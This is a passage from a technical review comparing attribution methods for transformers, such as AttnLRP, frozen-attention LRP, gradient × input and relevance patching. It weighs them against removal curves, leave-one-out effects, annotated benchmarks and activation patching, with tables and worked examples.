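The two LRP variants score much closer together when the same test is run on image classifiers. With the γ-rule in both, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP scored 6.06 on one vision transformer, and the gaps were 3% and 1% on two larger ones. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from 2,000 altered copies of each image, scored 4.71 on the first model. It assigned scores to about 100 image regions rather than to pixels, which limits how finely it can order the removals.

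### Prompts the model has never seen

Zero embeddings never occur in a language model's training, so the logit may fall because the input is unlike the training data rather than because the removed tokens mattered. This is the most serious objection to removal tests, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge it.

After a token's embedding is set to zero, its position still picks up a blend of the preceding text, unless the token comes first in the prompt. In a model with RMSNorm and no biases, the zero vector gives a query, key and value of zero in the first layer. The position's attention scores are then all zero, so its attention output is an equal average of the values at all positions up to its own. The next RMSNorm scales that average up to full size.

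The usual reply is to use both removal orders. Suppose that removing $k$ tokens lowers the logit by an extra amount $d_k$, whichever tokens they are. Both curves then drop by the same amounts, and $\Delta A$ doesn't change. Results on a vision transformer illustrate why this matters:

| Method | LeRF area | MoRF area | $\Delta A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 7.67 | 1.48 | 6.19 |
| AtMan | 6.27 | 5.57 | 0.70 |
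| SmoothGrad | 3.58 | 3.63 | −0.04 |

With SmoothGrad, the logit falls as fast when the lowest-scored pixels are removed first as when the highest-scored pixels are. This is probably because SmoothGrad's noisy scores scatter the removed pixels over the whole image, which does damage in either order. The problem shows up in the difference between the MoRF and LeRF areas. The MoRF area alone makes SmoothGrad look far better than AtMan, because the logit falls much faster when SmoothGrad's top pixels are removed first than when AtMan's are.

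The reply works only to the extent that the damage is the same for both orders. Removing some tokens may disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the prediction. For example, if many attention heads rely on the start-of-text marker, zeroing it could disturb the whole model, and a method that ranks the marker first would score better as a result.

Damage that cancels can also make the test less informative. If the model in the five-token example always gave the same logit once two tokens were removed, the curves would differ only at the first removal. The best ranking would then score 1 instead of 4.67, the same as every other ranking with "great" at the top and "slow" at the bottom.

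A more direct remedy is to test models trained with missing inputs. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, did this with scGPT, a transformer whose tokens represent genes and their activity levels in a cell. During pretraining, they hid 32, 64 or 96 of a cell's 128 genes and had the model reconstruct them. They then attached a second network, STATE, to predict how cells respond when a gene is altered, and trained the two together.

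In the combined model, masking the most relevant genes first changed the predictions more than masking the least relevant first, with a difference in area of about 0.5. The ranking of genes changed little when the researchers replaced AttnLRP's attention rules in STATE with frozen attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.999 for relevance within a cell and 0.946 for relevance across all the cells that STATE processes together. These results are good evidence that the relevance scores identify genes the model uses, although scGPT was pretrained with masking and STATE was not.

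Some language models have the same property. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that learns by restoring masked tokens. The share of masked tokens in its training texts varies from none to all. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", and a prompt with any number of tokens masked resembles the inputs used in training.

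The objection is much weaker for such a model, but masking still measures something slightly different from deletion. A model trained to restore masked tokens can often infer the missing one from its neighbors. If the mask covers "York" in "New York City", the logit may barely change even though the model relied on "York" when it was present. Masking also can't be used to determine how faithful an attribution is for LLaMA 2, which was trained without masks.

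### The choice of replacement

A removed token can be replaced with "UNK", a zero embedding or a trained mask, and the ranking of methods may depend on which is used. Ali and colleagues used "UNK" and Achtibat and colleagues used a zero embedding, so the difference in gradient × input's ranking between their studies could come partly from the replacement as well as from the size of the models.

A zero replacement might also favor LRP, whose rules for products and activation functions correspond to a comparison with zero. If so, part of AttnLRP's lead would come from a match between the method and the test. However, when Achtibat and colleagues removed pixels by setting them to zero, KernelSHAP did better with a reference value of 0.5 than with zero, so matching the reference to the replacement doesn't automatically raise the score. KernelSHAP is a different kind of method, though, and repeating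 the LLaMA 2 comparison with several replacements would be a stronger check.

### Annotated answers and subjects

Tests that compare the scores with human annotations avoid strange inputs altogether, because they leave the prompt intact. Achtibat and colleagues used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages in which annotators marked the answer, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. As in their ablation on Mixtral, the first number is the accuracy of the most relevant token, and the number in parentheses is the overlap with the marked answer:

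| Method | Mixtral 8x7b | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Gradient × input | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| AtMan | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AttnLRP is first or tied for first in accuracy on both models, as in the removal tests. The other methods rank very differently than they did in those tests. CP-LRP falls behind gradient × input on Mixtral, although it was far ahead on LLaMA 2. AtMan, which did worse than a random order on IMDB, is among the best methods here and has the highest overlap on Mixtral.

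This is partly because these tests measure plausibility, the agreement between a score and what a person would point to. One question is which country Normandy is in. AttnLRP gives the most relevance to "France" in the passage, while CP-LRP gives the most to "Normandy", which the test counts as an error. But the model can hardly find the right sentence without using the word "Normandy", so an attribution that stresses it could still be faithful.

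Arras and colleagues built a stricter benchmark from grammar. In an English sentence the subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so a model that picks the right form should be relying on the subject. From natural text they collected about 29,000 samples and explained the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. The table gives the share of correctly predicted samples in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens:

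| Model | Gradient × input | LRP, frozen attention | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.292 | 0.688 | 0.775 | none | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.212 | 0.560 | 0.641 | none | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.262 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.321 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.365 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.377 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.241 |

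Both LRP variants do far better than gradient × input on all six models. AttnLRP does better than frozen attention weights on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why.

Gated MLPs explain at most part of why the better LRP variant differs between models. The two variants handle products differently, so AttnLRP's lead on Llama, which has gated MLPs, may come partly from the MLPs. BERT and GPT-2 have plain MLPs, for which both variants use the same identity rule. Any difference between the variants on these two models must therefore come from attention, and AttnLRP does better on one model and worse on the other.

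ALTI-Logit freezes attention weights and normalization scales, but it leaves each MLP's contribution at the position where the model makes its prediction instead of tracing it back to any token. On GPT-2 it finds the subject most often, so that task evidently doesn't require propagating relevance through the MLPs. On the Llama models, however, ALTI-Logit falls well behind AttnLRP.

Arras and colleagues found that an earlier version of this benchmark had marked the first subject in the sentence as the correct token, even when it belonged to another verb. On a related measure, the mean reciprocal rank of the subject, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with the earlier annotations and 0.81 with the corrected ones. That change is larger than many of the differences between methods.

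Comparison with annotated answers also stops distinguishing good methods when they all score near the maximum. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which applies rules to 47 elementary tensor operations instead of whole layers and so needs no special code for a new architecture. On SQuAD v2, it reaches a top-token accuracy of 93.7% for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large. These scores are similar to the 94% that AttnLRP and gradient-weighted rollout both reach on the larger Flan-T5-XL, although the models differ.

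For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the terms. Bach and colleagues gave this same division as a counterexample because it hides whether a contribution is positive or negative. A test that checks only for the top token may never reveal this problem.

In removal tests on image classifiers, DynamicLRP scored an area between the curves of 1.77 on VGG, an older convolutional network, compared with 1.69 for a specialized LRP implementation. On a vision transformer, the two were equivalent. These results support the claim that rules for elementary operations can replace hand-written ones, but they don't help in choosing among rules for a language model's MLPs.

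### Frozen attention or AttnLRP

The single-cell study also compares the two LRP variants in a removal test. Besides scGPT, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested two language models, Pythia-410M and Gemma 2 2B, that earlier researchers had adapted to read a cell as a sentence made up of the names of its most active genes, in decreasing order of activity. A linear classifier on top of the frozen model predicts the cell type, and the attribution explains the classifier's logit.

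| Method | Pythia-410M, $\Delta A$ | Gemma 2 2B, $\Delta A$ | scGPT, $\Delta A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, frozen attention | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

AttnLRP's rules are 7% better on Pythia and 4% better on scGPT, but 13% worse on Gemma. The researchers therefore analyzed Gemma with frozen attention weights, the LN-rule, the identity rule, and the half rule for its gated MLPs. *RelP* uses the same combination.

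Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this metric both to choose the LRP rules for each model and to conclude that LRP is the best method. Choosing the better of two variants on the test itself raises LRP's score a little. This increase can't explain LRP's lead over gradient × input. On Pythia, however, integrated gradients is only 3% behind the weaker LRP variant, and the study gives no error margins for these scores.

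Gradient × input has negative scores on Pythia and Gemma, meaning that removing its top tokens first lowers the logit less than removing its bottom tokens first. This is consistent with the finding that normalization can reverse the sign of the embeddings' total score. However, flipping the signs does not always help. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that some gradient × input heatmaps looked inverted, but reversing the scores on a subset of their data brought no improvement.

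The most consistent result across these studies is that LRP with corrected normalization ranks tokens better than gradient × input. This holds for Ali and colleagues' nine datasets, LLaMA 2, the three single-cell models and the grammar benchmark. The one exception is CP-LRP on Mixtral's annotated answers. It is less clear whether AttnLRP ranks tokens better than LRP with frozen attention weights. AttnLRP is clearly better on LLaMA 2, where its rules for the gated MLPs also differ, but worse on Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Integrated gradients ranges from nearly as good as LRP to worse than chance.

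### Correct rankings with wrong amounts

All the removal tests use the scores only to rank tokens. In the five-token example, the scores 4, 1, 0, −1 and −2 add up to the logit of 2 and give an area of 4.67. If a method assigned 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the same tokens, it would overstate the total by 13 and count "slow" in the film's favor, but the area would still be 4.67.

Scores that conserve relevance can do worse. Dividing the logit in proportion to the absolute contributions gives "great" 1, "slow" 0.5, "cast" and "plot" 0.25 each and "but" 0. These scores add up to the logit of 2, but their area is only 2.33. Conservation can therefore improve the result of a removal test only when a loss or surplus of relevance would otherwise change the order of the tokens. Doubling every score would leave the removal curve unchanged. The doubling at gated MLPs could change the curve, because it doesn't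 affect all routes through the model equally.

The ranking is enough for a heatmap, since a typical user wants to know which words mattered most. But the amounts of relevance matter for claims such as "this token supplied half of the logit" and for adding up relevance over groups of tokens.

The single-cell study includes one check that comes closer to testing the size of the relevance scores. Its combined model has a separate input that identifies the altered gene. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed this input, the correlation between predicted and actual responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035, so the model depends on it heavily. Across conditions, the input's relevance agreed well with the change in output after its removal (an absolute rank correlation of 0.814). This check compares a score with the effect of removing only the input it describes, rather than with the combined effect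 of many removals, although a rank correlation still ignores scale. The equivalent for text is to remove one token at a time.

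## Comparing relevance with removing one token

Leave-one-out (LOO) is the drop in the output when one token leaves the prompt and all the others stay. With $x_{\setminus i}$ for the prompt without token $i$,

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) .$$

Leave-one-out (LOO) measures how much the logit changes when one token is removed, so one can compare the result directly with that token's relevance. A removal curve tests only the ranking of the tokens. If a token has a relevance of 3 but removing it lowers the logit by 0.5, the score misstates the effect of removal, even if the token's rank is right.

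How strictly this tests the size of the scores depends on the measure used, which is usually the Pearson correlation. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. In the film review from the removal tests, the LOO values are 4, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The inflated scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 correlate with them at 0.96, whereas dividing the logit in proportion to absolute contributions gives a correlation of only 0.63. Doubling all the scores, or adding the same number to each, leaves the correlation unchanged, so it tests the relative differences between scores but not their absolute size.

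### Redundant and jointly necessary tokens

Leave-one-out (LOO) values can mislead when tokens interact. Suppose a prompt says twice that Anna lives in Norway and then asks for Anna's country. The logit for "Norway" is 4 if at least one mention is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either mention alone leaves the logit at 4, so each has a LOO value of zero, although removing both lowers the logit by 4.

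Now suppose the prompt includes the facts that Anna lives in Oslo and that this city is in Norway. The logit depends on both "Oslo" and "Norway", so removing either token lowers it from 4 to 0. Each token therefore receives the whole effect of 4, and the two values add up to 8.

A conserving method that treats the two tokens alike gives each a score of 2 in both prompts. These scores correctly predict the effect of removing both tokens, but not of removing just one. They are also the same whether the tokens are redundant or jointly necessary, while LOO scores differ. A mismatch between relevance and LOO therefore doesn't always mean the relevance scores are wrong.

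Ancona and colleagues make this precise with a property called sensitivity-$n$. A method has this property if, for every group of $n$ inputs, the scores add up to the effect of removing the group. LOO has it for $n = 1$ by definition. Completeness is the same property with $n$ equal to the total number of inputs, provided the output is zero when all of them are removed. In their experiments on image and text classifiers, the sum of LOO scores predicted the effect of removing a group less accurately as the group grew. On one digit classifier, removing pixels in order of their LOO scores changed the output fastest at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect.

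Long prompts often contain redundant content. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) deliberately repeats content in the context and finds that methods scoring each piece by its marginal effect fail.

### Implementation invariance

LOO has a clear advantage over LRP because it depends only on the function a network computes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this property implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. Ordinary gradients satisfy this requirement because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps. LRP modifies the backward pass, so it may give different attributions to networks that compute the same function.

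The $z^+$-rule can give most of the relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. Let $f = x_1$ with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and add two hidden neurons that both copy $x_2$ and enter the output with weights 10 and −10. They cancel, so the function is unchanged, but the $z^+$-rule ignores the negative contribution and gives 91% of the relevance to $x_2$. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies a similar change to an image classifier and moves nearly all the relevance to parts of the image with no connection to the output. The 0-rule gives $x_2$ zero relevance in the example above because it matches gradient × input on linear layers.

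*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that AttnLRP's half rule also violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function give the same attributions. Its example is $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ and $x_3 = 4$, so $y = 24$. If a network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, the half rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which is then split into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If the network multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

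| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule, $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half rule, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Uniform rule, one product of three | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The first two rows come from You and colleagues. The third follows from the uniform rule that Achtibat and colleagues state for any number of factors, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same scores. So the problem comes from applying the rule to two factors at a time, and it disappears if the software applies the rule to the whole product at once.

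As with a gated unit, no conserving rule can match LOO here. Gradient × input is invariant and matches LOO, but it can do so because it doesn't conserve relevance. So for products, conserving relevance conflicts with matching LOO.

### Two equivalent attention networks

Linear attention omits the softmax, so its output $QK^\top V$ can be computed as either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the values in the first order and half to the queries in the second. Softmax attention doesn't allow this regrouping, because it applies the softmax to the query-key product before multiplying by the values.

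You and colleagues tested both orders on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They shrank each image to 14 × 14 pixels and treated every pixel as a token. The two one-layer networks shared their weights and classified about 85% of the digits correctly. To measure LOO, the researchers set one pixel at a time to zero. The table gives the average correlations:

| Method | Between the two networks | With LOO, first network | With LOO, second network |
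|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The order of multiplication clearly changes AttnLRP's explanation, but the larger problem is that neither explanation agrees much with LOO. Invariance to the order doesn't solve this problem, since integrated gradients gives identical scores for both networks and still disagrees with LOO.

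The negative values need careful interpretation because You et al. first divide each example's scores by their sum. Dividing by a positive sum leaves the correlation unchanged, but dividing by a negative one flips the sign of every score and so of the correlation. Both LOO values and relevance scores can have negative sums.

The result matters most for models that contain linear attention or related recurrent layers. In an ordinary transformer, any disagreement between AttnLRP and LOO must have other causes.

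### Frozen attention against AttnLRP in BERT

You and colleagues then compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, which freezes the attention weights, on two versions of the 12-layer BERT-base model, one fine-tuned on SST-2 and the other on IMDB. They removed a token by masking it, so that no position could attend to it, and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They also ran removal curves:

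| Method | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, area | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP matches LOO much more closely than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly better area between the removal curves. Each method does better on one half of the area test. Removing AttnLRP's most relevant tokens first lowers the average logit further (0.05, against 0.22 for CP-LRP), while removing CP-LRP's least relevant tokens first keeps it higher (1.00, against 0.88 for AttnLRP).

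On IMDB, the correlations are practically equal and CP-LRP has the better area, so the two measures do not conflict. For LLaMA 2 on IMDB, AttnLRP led instead, partly because of gated MLPs, which BERT lacks.

The first row may be the most informative. Ranking tokens by LOO itself gives a lower area than either LRP method, and on IMDB less than half of CP-LRP's, which could not happen if the area test and LOO measured the same thing. LOO measures the effect of the first removal from an intact prompt, while the area averages over the whole sequence of removals, most of which come after other tokens are gone. Removing tokens in chunks of 16 on IMDB widens the gap further, because a chunk can matter even when no single token in it does.

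None of the methods is a good substitute for LOO on long texts. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variance in the LOO values, and a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only 27%.

### Changing one layer at a time

To find out where the difference arises, You and colleagues started with AttnLRP and switched individual layers or groups of layers to CP-LRP's treatment of attention. A selection of their results:

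| Layers with frozen attention | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 7 only | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 6.36 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
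| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

You and colleagues conclude that freezing attention helps most in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this well, since freezing the last six layers raises the correlation to 0.55, slightly above the value for freezing all twelve. The IMDB results don't fit the pattern. Freezing the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 while raising the area, and the best correlation, 0.30, comes from freezing the first seven to nine layers.

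The SST areas also vary erratically with which layers are frozen. Freezing layer 7 alone lowers the area by 0.09, and freezing layer 10 alone raises it by 0.10. The area is 0.98 with layers 2 to 12 frozen, but 0.79 when layer 1 is frozen as well. AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP means little next to changes this large, and the study reports no error margins. The difference in correlation on SST is much larger and grows steadily as more layers change, so it is probably real.

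You et al. attribute the difference mainly to AttnLRP's softmax rule. They suspect that the rule's linear approximation fails when attention scores are large but similar. For two scores of 10, each weight is 0.5, and setting one score to zero would lower its weight by almost 0.5. The linear approximation gives a drop of 2.5, about five times the actual drop.

This is a plausible source of error, but the ablation doesn't isolate it. Switching a layer to CP-LRP blocks the softmax and also doubles the relevance that goes to the values, as You and colleagues acknowledge, so the improvement could come from either change. A version that makes only one of the changes would separate their effects.

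### Masking a token or zeroing it

The choice of removal may also favor CP-LRP. When a mask hides token $j$ from an attention head, the softmax redistributes its weight over the remaining tokens in proportion to theirs. If the logit is the head's output, $f = \sum_j a_jv_j$, the drop is

$$f - f_{\setminus j} = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(v_j - f).$$

Setting the token's embedding to zero is different, because the token then still receives attention. The two-token head from the discussion of softmax, with attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 8 and −8, gives:

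| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when masked | 12.00 | −4.00 |
| Drop when embedding is zero | 8.98 | 0.00 |
| Frozen attention weights | 6.00 | −2.00 |
| AttnLRP | 4.20 | −0.55 |
| Gradient × input | 10.80 | −0.20 |

Masking B here hides its key and value but keeps its query, because the model makes its prediction at B. The frozen-weight scores are exactly half the effects of masking. When a token's embedding is replaced with zeros instead, AttnLRP comes closer to the right proportions than the frozen-weight scores do, and gradient × input comes closest.

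This example can't show how large the effect is in a real model like BERT, which has many heads and layers, but it does show that the two kinds of removal can favor different rules. You et al. note that masking may also produce inputs unlike the training data, and they tested no other removal method for text.

The comparison also leaves out gradient × input, which is a serious gap because that method matches LOO exactly in the three-factor example. Normalization might still ruin its scores in BERT, as it does in removal tests, but these experiments don't test this. The results cover only one architecture, with plain MLPs and LayerNorm, so they don't show which rule best predicts LOO in a current language model.

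### Treating attention as a single unit

As a remedy, the preprint by You and colleagues suggests applying one propagation rule to a larger block of attention instead of separate rules to each product and softmax. The suggestion, which the workshop version omits, follows an older fix for batch normalization in image classifiers. At test time, batch normalization is a linear map with fixed coefficients, so one can merge it into the neighboring layer and apply a single rule to the result.

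Attention isn't linear, so merging its steps doesn't by itself supply a rule. Shapley values of the whole head are one candidate. In the two-token example, with zero embeddings for absent tokens, they are 6.49 for A and −2.49 for B. They conserve the logit of 4 and don't depend on how the software computes the head. But calculating them exactly requires the head's output for every subset of tokens, which is impossible for a long prompt. You and colleagues don't specify or test a block rule.

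A block rule would also be invariant only to changes inside the block. If a model multiplies the head's output by a gate, the result again depends on whether the block includes the gate.

Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP instead defines rules for elementary operations, which cover 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models. However, rewriting the same calculation with different operations can change the scores, a problem that rules for larger blocks would prevent.

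### Choosing a rule when the tests disagree

Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods conflict, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That fits the three-factor product, where a method can conserve the output or match LOO but not both. It only partly fits the choice between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, because neither follows from LOO and both predict it poorly. The intended use is a better guide to that choice.

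On SST, frozen attention weights were better for predicting the effect of removing one word from a short text. Removal curves are the more relevant test for finding a set of words that together support an output, and on BERT they show no consistent advantage for AttnLRP. On the same family of models, AttnLRP did better on the grammar benchmark of Arras and colleagues, which tests whether a method identifies the word that determined a prediction through the attention pattern.

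LOO values can also be computed directly. By the count in *AttriBoT* (2024), which measures the drop in the log-probability of a model's response, a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 1,001 forward passes. That is practical for a few prompts but not for millions. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives a randomized algorithm that estimates all the values together. It replaces the on-off mask for each token with a continuous one and computes the few values with the highest variance exactly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the model's computation and the required accuracy, with no separate factor for the number of tokens. If such estimates work well in practice, there will be less reason to use LRP to approximate LOO with less computation. It will then make more sense to judge LRP by what LOO doesn't provide, such as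 scores for every internal component from a single backward pass.

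## Comparing relevance with activation patching

LRP also assigns relevance scores to attention heads, MLPs and single neurons. Researchers can't test these scores by deleting words from a prompt. The usual test for internal components is activation patching, which overwrites a component's activation while the model runs and measures how the output changes.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

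The replacement activation usually comes from a second prompt. For example, the original prompt might be "Then, Maya and Leo went to the park. Maya gave a book to", which should continue with "Leo". The second prompt swaps the two names, so the answer becomes "Maya". One runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then runs the original prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second prompt. If this shifts the prediction toward "Maya", the component carries information about who receives the book.

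Let $f$ be the logit of "Leo" minus the logit of "Maya". Write $a_n$ for the activation of component $n$ on the original prompt $x$, and $a'_n$ for its activation on the second prompt. The effect of patching is

$$\mathrm{AP}(n) = f\big(x \mid a_n \leftarrow a'_n\big) - f(x),$$

averaged over many pairs of prompts. Every component needs its own forward pass, which becomes expensive for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, replaces the extra runs with a linear estimate:

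$$\mathrm{AtP}(n) = (a'_n - a_n)^\top\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_n}.$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes to compute the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients for all components at once. Its formula is gradient × input with the activation replaced by the difference between two activations, so it has the same weaknesses as gradient × input.

### Where the linear estimate fails

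*RelP* repeats Nanda's observation that attribution patching does badly on the residual stream, whose activations are large and pass through normalization, and on the first MLP of GPT-2 Small.

Normalization makes the gradient just before the last RMSNorm orthogonal to the residual stream, so $a_n^\top \nabla f = 0$ and the estimate reduces to $a_n'^\top \nabla f$. This includes the effect of adding the patched activation $a_n'$ but omits the effect of removing the original activation $a_n$.

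Suppose the final stream has two coordinates, with value $(5, 0)$ on the original prompt and $(0, 5)$ on the second prompt. Let $f$ be the first normalized coordinate minus the second. Patching the stream changes $f$ from 1.41 to −1.41, a drop of 2.83. The gradient of $f$ at the original stream is $(0, -0.283)$, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 1.41, half the actual drop. With the normalization scale frozen, the coefficients are $(0.283, -0.283)$ and the prediction is exact.

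The first MLP of GPT-2 Small acts as an extension of the token embedding. Patching its output at the position of a name is nearly the same as swapping the name, which is a large change at the bottom of the network. The error arises in the layers above, all of which lie between the change and the logits. The MLP's own GELU does not contribute, because the patch overwrites the output computed after it.

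### Relevance patching

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the procedure and replaces the gradient with the propagation coefficient $c_n$ from LRP:

$$\mathrm{RelP}(n) = (a'_n - a_n)^\top\, c_n .$$

RelP still requires two forward passes and one backward pass. If the replacement activation is zero, the formula gives $-a_n^\top c_n$, which is the negative of the component's relevance. Ordinary relevance therefore estimates how far the output would fall if the component were set to zero, and RelP extends this estimate to other replacements.

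The experiments in *RelP* freeze the normalization scales (the LN-rule), use the identity rule for activation functions and add the half rule in models with gated MLPs. The paper also lists a rule for transformers that freezes attention weights, but the experiments do not use it, so gradients flow through attention as usual and the surplus remains. Any improvement over attribution patching must therefore come from the rules for MLPs and normalization, which makes this a cleaner test of those rules than the comparisons between AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

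The task is the one in the example, called indirect object identification. The researchers built 100 prompt pairs from three sentence templates, computed patching effects for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and correlated each estimate with the actual effects:

| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | RelP | Residual stream, AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
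| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
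| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP correlates more strongly with activation patching than attribution patching does in 23 of the 24 comparisons. For MLP outputs, it raises the average correlation over the eight models from 0.48 to 0.93, and the correlation in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956. The gain is smaller for attention outputs, where attribution patching already works well in six of the eight models.

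The half rule cannot explain most of the gains. The five GPT-2 and Pythia models have plain MLPs, so only the LN-rule and the identity rule differ from ordinary backpropagation in them, and they show some of the largest gains.

*RelP* traces attribution patching's errors to noisy gradients in deep networks. That may be true of GPT-2 Large, where the estimates for attention outputs are also poor, but it fits GPT-2 Small less well. In a GPT-2 block, the gradients for the attention output and the MLP output differ only by the route through that block's MLP, so the two sets of estimates use nearly the same gradients. Yet in GPT-2 Small the estimates correlate with patching at 0.979 for attention outputs and 0.195 for MLP outputs. The difference must come from how large the activation changes are and which layers they occur in. For small changes, the true gradient gives a good estimate, often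 better than the frozen coefficient does, as when a GELU's input moves from 1 to 0.9. It is therefore unsurprising that attribution patching does better than RelP only for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small.

A Pearson correlation can also depend heavily on one component. If the true effects of five components are 4, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and an estimate is exact for the last four but assigns zero to the first, the correlation is −0.13. In GPT-2 Small, much of the jump in correlation from 0.195 to 0.992 may come from correcting the estimate for the first MLP, which has the most visible mismatch of the MLPs in the paper's heatmaps. The improvement still matters, because researchers most want to find the component with the largest effect.

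RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models. Its relevance scores for the residual stream have a correlation of 0.549 with the patching effects, which accounts for 30% of their variance. The comparison includes only one model of that size, so the cause could be its scale, its architecture or the way it solves the task.

### The LN-rule or the identity rule

No ablation in *RelP* separates the LN-rule from the identity rule. Theory doesn't settle which of them matters more, because their effects interact. Take the stream that changes from $(5, 0)$ to $(0, 5)$ again, and compare reading the normalized difference directly with reading it through a GELU:

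| Treatment | Direct reading | Through a GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | −2.83 | −1.41 |
| Ordinary gradient | −1.41 | −1.60 |
| LN-rule only | −2.83 | −3.19 |
| Identity rule only | −1.41 | −1.30 |
| Both rules | −2.83 | −2.61 |

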